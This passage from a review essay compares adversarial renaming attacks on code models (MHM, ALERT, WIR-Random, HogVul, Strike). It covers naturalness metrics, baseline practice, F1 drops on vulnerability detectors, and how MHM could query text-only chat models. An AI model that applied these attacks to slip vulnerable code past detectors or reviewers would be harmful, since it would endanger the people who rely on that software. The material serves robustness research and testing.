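- Code similarity is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's vectors for the program before and after the attack, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.
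- Edit distance is the number of single-character changes that turn the old names into the new ones.

MHM and WIR-Random, the two attacks that use random names, did worst on all four. ALERT and ACCENT, which choose names for their similarity or fit, had the highest code similarity and the lowest edit distances. The similarity scores cover a very narrow range, averaging about 0.97 across all the attacks, so a difference in the second decimal place can be substantial.

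Edit distance matches intuition in the buffer example. Turning `buffer` into `queue` takes four edits, and turning it into `qmp_async_cmd_handler` takes 19. But the measure only compares spellings. Changing `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` takes two edits, while changing `count` to `total` takes four, even though `total` is a good name.

Code similarity has a different bias, which favors ALERT. ALERT selects names whose CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT vectors are close to the original's, which tends to raise its score on a measure based on CodeBERT vectors.

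Mu and colleagues compared these measures with their six programmers' ratings. Averaged over three types of correlation coefficient, the correlation with the ratings was about 0.44 in absolute value for both code similarity and edit distance, but only 0.21 and 0.30 for the two change rates. The measures can support the finding that MHM's programs look less natural than ALERT's, but they are a poor substitute for human ratings.

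### Whether naturalness matters

Yang and colleagues argue that a machine needs only a program that runs, but people also rely on names to understand code. They report that reviewers in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad identifier names or breaches of coding conventions. An attacker who wants to slip vulnerable code into such a project has to fool both the automatic detector and the reviewer, and the reviewer could easily reject the name `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Du and colleagues question the practical usefulness of MHM and WIR-Random for the same reason.

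This is a good objection to using MHM to get code past a reviewer, but not every attack involves a reviewer. A programmer who wants to stay anonymous may only need to mislead an authorship classifier, and can publish code with strange names if nobody has to approve it.

The objection is weaker still when developers use MHM to test their own model. Zhang and colleagues require an adversarial example to be a valid program with the same behavior as the original, and a functionality classifier ought to handle every such program. Requiring natural-looking names can only remove renamings from the search, so a model could pass the test and still fail on other valid programs.

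People also differ in which names they find natural. Someone who knows Chinese would see the variable `sushu` in the OJ data as a sensible name for a prime number, but other readers might take it for a random string. Wen and colleagues point out that naming conventions vary between cultures, organizations and fields, and that a model should work with all of them. They still want the new names in a test to be natural and hard to notice. A panel of three or four people with similar backgrounds could reject names that are ordinary elsewhere.

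The preference for natural names persists even when nobody has to be deceived. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) say they aim to test robustness rather than evade a real service, yet they require altered code to remain "contextually natural". They reason that plausible programs make a more useful test. Developers with limited time may well prefer to fix failures that their users are likely to meet. Testing with odd names alone would also be incomplete, because a model can learn to resist names from MHM's vocabulary and remain vulnerable to those ALERT suggests.

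ALERT's names were rated more natural than MHM's, but this gave its attacks almost no protection against a defense that replaces odd names. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 replace unnatural names in successful attacks on CodeBERT. CodeBERT then correctly classified 97.5% of MHM's examples in clone detection and 97.4% in vulnerability detection, compared with 95.8% and 98.7% of ALERT's. ALERT may have fared no better because its names were still odd enough for GPT-4 to replace.

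### Names outside the training data

Du and colleagues suggest that odd names may partly explain MHM's high success rate. A model learns from programs in which names usually suit their purpose, so it is more likely to be wrong when a renaming produces a program unlike any of these. Du and colleagues offer this only as "a potential reason" and don't test it.

The idea needs some refinement for MHM, because its names often come from the training programs. A name such as `maxindex` can appear in the training data without being used there for a prime number. The combination of the name and the surrounding code is then outside the training data.

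Even so, oddness can't be the whole explanation. Random strings are about as unlike normal names as possible, yet they hardly ever fooled the clone detectors that Wen and colleagues attacked. A name can also evidently mislead a model without looking strange to people. The developers accepted most of the names chosen for whole-program similarity, and averaged over all four of Wen and colleagues' tasks, these names did better than random strings with every search except MHM.

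How strange code looks to people may not be closely related to how unusual it is for a model. Mu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their programmers' ratings and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of code. Low human ratings for MHM's programs are therefore weak evidence that the programs are unusual for the attacked model.

GPT-4's success in repairing the attacks also doesn't show whether unfamiliar names or misleading clues cause the errors. Replacing `maxindex` with a more suitable name both makes the program more typical and removes a clue to the wrong label, and either change could restore the correct prediction. A better test would compare successful and unsuccessful renamings of the same program, using names of similar length from the same list. If unfamiliarity causes the errors, a language model trained on the same programs as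 the classifier should assign lower probability to the successful versions. If misleading clues cause them, the new names in the successful versions should be common in training programs with the wrong label.

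## How MHM became the standard baseline

Researchers who propose a new attack usually compare it with an existing one, called a baseline, on the same models. MHM was the standard baseline for attacks that rename identifiers from about 2022. It was a sensible choice at first because there were few alternatives. By 2026, new attacks were competing mainly with ALERT, partly because of an experiment that restricted MHM to ALERT's names.

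### Why researchers chose it

*Security of Language Models for Code*, a survey of 68 papers, lists only four black-box attacks from 2019 and 2020 on code models. Two disguise or imitate a program's author, and a third misleads models that suggest names for functions. Only the fourth, MHM, targets functionality classification. Another renaming attack from 2020, DAMP, needs gradients and therefore white-box access.

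Yang and colleagues give three reasons for comparing ALERT with MHM. MHM needs no gradients, it uses the model's confidence as well as its predicted label, and its success rate was about ten times that of other black-box attacks. The first two reasons are good because ALERT works under the same conditions.

The third argument is weaker because it compares MHM's success rate with the drop in performance caused by another attack, and the two attacks faced different models on different tasks. Their example of a less successful attack is a method by Pour and colleagues, which lowered the performance of code2vec, a network that predicts function names, by 2.05 percentage points. MHM's success rate of 71.3% would lower the accuracy of the original LSTM by much more, about 66 points.

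MHM also had practical advantages. Consistent renaming produces a valid program by construction, so researchers don't have to discard broken ones. Zhang and colleagues also released their code and data. This helped Du, Wen and colleagues (2024) when they tested a new vulnerability detector in *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They could use MHM as the renaming attack. They also wanted an attack that inserts dead code, meaning code with no effect on the result. The obvious candidate was DIP, but they could not find public code for it, so they wrote a simpler version themselves.

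### The port that came with ALERT

Yang and colleagues extended MHM to Java and Python and connected it to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Their repository gave other researchers two working attacks and data for vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution.

Later groups reused much of this material. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, used the same data and training settings for CODA, an attack that makes a program resemble others with a different label. That paper is an early version of *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*. *HogVul* prepares its datasets and chooses its candidate names as ALERT does. Duan and colleagues split their clone-detection data as Yang and colleagues did, into 90,102 training pairs, 4,000 validation pairs and 4,000 test pairs.

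The port also spread a particular version of MHM, which renames only local variables and stops after 100 iterations. The package made MHM easy to reuse and included ALERT, its replacement.

### How surveys classify it

*Security of Language Models for Code* classifies MHM as a black-box attack on functionality classifiers. Its two tables of such attacks list 32 others, but it mentions a comparison with MHM for only five: ACCENT, ALERT, CARROT, RNNS and STRUCK, a 2024 attack that exploits program structure. Its descriptions are short, so some of the other papers may also have run MHM. Still, MHM can fairly be called the standard baseline only among identifier-renaming attacks and closely related ones.

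The survey gives MHM's success rates as 46.4% on the LSTM and 54.7% on ASTNN. Zhang and colleagues measured these rates after adversarial training, so a reader who relied on the survey would underestimate the attack's success rates on the original models by 25 and 37 percentage points, respectively.

Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, review 45 papers that change a program without changing its behavior and check whether a model's output stays the same. They group the methods by how each one chooses its changes, and they classify MHM as "sampling-based." Other groups include gradient-based methods, evolutionary methods, and "one-pass" methods, which apply changes without feedback. They identify two descendants of MHM, one restricted to similar names and one, evidently CARROT, that uses gradients.

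This grouping fits the published algorithm better than it fits the later programs. CARROT accepts only improvements, so it is a form of hill climbing, and the released MHM code seems to be nearly as strict. Asgari and colleagues also write that MHM accepts a name with probability proportional to the fall in the model's confidence. Under that rule, MHM would never accept a renaming that made the model more confident, although the Metropolis-Hastings rule sometimes does.

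### A test of VulLLM

In 2024, Du and colleagues built VulLLM, a vulnerability detector whose best version is based on CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it to judge whether a function is vulnerable, point out the vulnerable lines, and explain the problem in words. The explanations in the training data came from GPT-4. They wanted the model to learn the causes of vulnerabilities instead of superficial clues such as names.

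They attacked VulLLM and also UniXcoder, which was the best of the seven older detectors in their study. For renaming, they chose MHM and WIR-Random because these had the highest success rates in the 2023 comparison by some of the same researchers. The results are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, which combine the share of vulnerable functions that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

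| Dataset | Detector | No attack | MHM | WIR-Random | Dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | UniXcoder | 67.3 | 25.0 | 4.4 | 37.8 |
| DiverseVul | VulLLM | 71.0 | 33.2 | 16.9 | 42.3 |
| ReVeal | UniXcoder | 59.6 | 20.5 | 2.2 | 31.9 |
| ReVeal | VulLLM | 64.5 | 40.1 | 25.3 | 46.9 |

MHM reduced UniXcoder's score by 63% on DiverseVul and 66% on ReVeal. VulLLM was more robust but still lost 53% and 38%. The difference between the detectors was larger on ReVeal, which neither had seen in training.

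VulLLM's better understanding of vulnerabilities may not explain the difference. During training, Du and colleagues also replaced 10% of the identifiers with random ones from the dataset, which is close to what MHM does and may have taught the model to pay less attention to names. They trained versions of VulLLM without the random names and without the extra tasks, but compared them only on unaltered programs. Attacking those versions with MHM would show which part of the training made VulLLM more robust.

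WIR-Random did more damage than MHM in every row, so MHM results alone don't measure the most damage that renaming can do to a detector. MHM had been well ahead in 2023, but that study measured success rates, which count all correctly classified programs equally. F1 doesn't count correctly identified safe functions, so a detector that misses every vulnerable function scores zero even if it classifies every safe one correctly. The two attacks may also have had different budgets.

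### How ALERT took its place

MHM began to drop out of comparisons as early as 2023. Tian and colleagues describe it as an existing attack but compare CODA only with CARROT and ALERT. They extended CARROT to Java and Python themselves, and MHM already had a port, so porting can't have been why they left it out. The later version of their paper mentions that ALERT outperformed MHM-NS.

Their results suggest that ALERT may be a poor substitute for MHM in functionality classification. On OJ, ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 10.0% of programs and GraphCodeBERT on 11.2%. The corresponding rates were 44.2% and 42.8% for CARROT, and 56.7% and 57.4% for CODA. MHM would have been a natural addition to this comparison, since Zhang and colleagues introduced it on OJ.

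The next table follows MHM through the comparisons discussed so far and two from 2026.

| Year | Study | Role of MHM |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yang and colleagues | Baseline for ALERT, restricted to ALERT's names |
| 2022 | *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* | Baseline for CARROT |
| 2023 | Tian and colleagues | Described, not run |
| 2023 | Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Baseline for RNNS |
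| 2023 | *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* | One of five attacks compared |
| 2024 | Du and colleagues | Robustness test for VulLLM |
| 2025 | Wen and colleagues | One of the searches compared |
| 2025 | Dipongkor and colleagues | Not run, ALERT used instead |
| 2026 | *HogVul* | Comparison of search paths only |
| 2026 | Duan and colleagues | Described, not run |

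HogVul attacks vulnerability detectors by renaming variables and rewriting structures, for example turning `while (1)` into `for (;;)`. Its success rate averaged about 26 percentage points higher than that of either baseline, ALERT or DIP. According to the paper's appendix, these baselines were chosen because they represent two kinds of change, are well known and publicly available, and have already been tested on the same models. Apart from the first, much the same reasons once favored MHM.

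Duan and colleagues present Strike, an attack that uses a language model to insert harmless statements, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements, then renames identifiers. They compare it with ALERT, BeamAttack, CODA and ITGen (a renaming attack that uses a statistical model to make fewer queries). They mention MHM only as an example of early work.

ALERT was the only baseline they could run on all three of their tasks. ITGen's public code covers only clone detection. CODA needs class labels, so it can't attack a model that writes summaries. BeamAttack needs specially prepared data, which they could not recreate for their vulnerability dataset. Being easy to run on different tasks helped MHM become a baseline, and it now helps ALERT in the same way.

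HogVul and Strike also make changes that MHM can't. Zhang and colleagues had suggested adding structural changes, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. A renaming attack can't fool a detector that replaces all names with standard ones before classification, but a structural attack still might. This is a good reason to add new baselines but not to drop MHM, since both new attacks also rename identifiers.

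An attack that beats ALERT may not beat MHM, which has often done better than ALERT when using its own candidate names. Rankings can also reverse between studies. BeamAttack's developers found it more successful than ALERT, but in experiments by Duan and colleagues, ALERT did better on clone detection, 17.9% to 14.2%.

### What "outperforms MHM" can mean

The abstract of the ALERT paper reports that ALERT outperforms "the baseline" by 14.07 percentage points on CodeBERT and 18.56 on GraphCodeBERT. This baseline is MHM-NS. The abstract also describes ALERT's examples as more natural than those of earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, but that comparison used the original MHM.

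So the two claims are supported by different versions of MHM, and the paper gives no success rate for the original. A reader could easily conclude that the original did worse in both comparisons.

Only the vulnerability data were in C, the language for which Zhang and colleagues wrote MHM. The clone-detection data were in Java and the authorship data in Python, so the results on both depend on the new port and on an iteration limit that Yang and colleagues had tried only on C.

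ALERT fooled both models more often than a port of MHM that used ALERT's candidate names, renamed only local variables and stopped after 100 iterations. The experiment did not measure how often MHM succeeds with its own candidate names. Yang and colleagues explain the restriction in the body of their paper, but later authors often repeat only that ALERT beat MHM.

HogVul uses particle swarm optimization and compares it with MHM, greedy search and a genetic algorithm by plotting the programs each one visits. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces complex data to two dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. The swarm's programs form tight clusters, while MHM's are scattered, and the paper interprets this scatter as a sign of poor guidance.

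Scatter is a weak reason to prefer another search, because a sampler is supposed to keep moving and a tight cluster could just as well be programs that the model still classifies correctly. The section gives no success rates or query counts for MHM and doesn't specify the names or the number of iterations. The paper also describes MHM as choosing names by semantic similarity. That would fit MHM-NS better than the original, which treats all names as equally good.

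The same section measures how much the renamings in the final population differ from one another, and it treats the swarm's low diversity as an advantage, although elsewhere the paper treats high diversity as an advantage for HogVul. MHM also has no population, because it works on one program at a time. If the comparison used several independent MHM runs, their renamings would differ more than those of particles that are all drawn towards the same best program.

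The plots and diversity scores show only that the swarm's candidates ended up closer together than MHM's. Showing that the swarm searches better would require comparing the two methods' success rates with the same names and the same number of queries.

Asgari and colleagues recommend that future studies use shared benchmarks and report query budgets, running times and success criteria. For MHM, a study should also report the source of the names, the kinds of identifier the attack could rename and the acceptance rule in the code. Duan and colleagues ran each baseline with its official code and default settings. This shows which version they tested but doesn't give the attacks equal budgets.

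### Large language models and text-only answers

VulLLM appears to be the only large language model with a published MHM result, though others are easy to miss because they may take up only a single row of a table. The result shows that MHM can run on the Code Llama family, where Dipongkor and colleagues could not use ALERT.

MHM needs the probability of the correct label. VulLLM answers with the text "0" or "1", but a researcher who runs the model can read the probability of each answer before the model picks one. Some chat services also return the logarithms of these probabilities. If the logarithm for the correct answer is −0.02, the probability of that answer is about 0.98 and the error probability is about 0.02, so MHM can proceed as usual.

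Asgari and colleagues note that many commercial models return only final predictions or logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. MHM can work with logits, because anyone who has the scores for all the labels can convert them into probabilities, but it cannot work with only a final prediction.

If a chat model returns only text, an attacker could estimate its error probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the wrong answers. This works only if the answers vary, and it takes many queries. With a true error probability of 0.02, there is a 67% chance that 20 answers will all be correct, in which case the estimate is zero and MHM can't divide by it. Estimating 0.02 with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 780 answers. Even with 20 answers per program, an attack that tests 3,000 programs would need 60,000 queries.

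Success would also be harder to define. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would give about 60 wrong answers in 3,000 attempts without any renaming. The attacker should therefore count a renaming as successful only if the model is usually wrong about the renamed program. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its final answer depends on that reasoning, so the attacker would need to measure that probability more than once.

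For tasks such as summarizing code, researchers replace the probability with a score for the generated text, such as BLEU. Duan and colleagues count a BLEU score of zero as a success, so they leave out programs whose summaries scored zero before the attack. MHM could use such a score in its acceptance ratio, but many renamings might leave the text unchanged. Those renamings would have a ratio of one, so MHM would accept them all without making progress.

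ALERT, HogVul and Strike also rely on probabilities when they attack classifiers, so this requirement doesn't explain why researchers moved away from MHM.

No test of MHM on a commercial chat model has turned up. Robustness tests of chat models often use a simpler method that needs no probabilities. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes tests on several models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with changes to characters, words or whole statements. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, most of the models were more robust to changed statements than to changed words. These tests apparently apply prepared changes instead of searching for the most harmful one, so a model could do well on them and still be vulnerable to a guided attack such as MHM.
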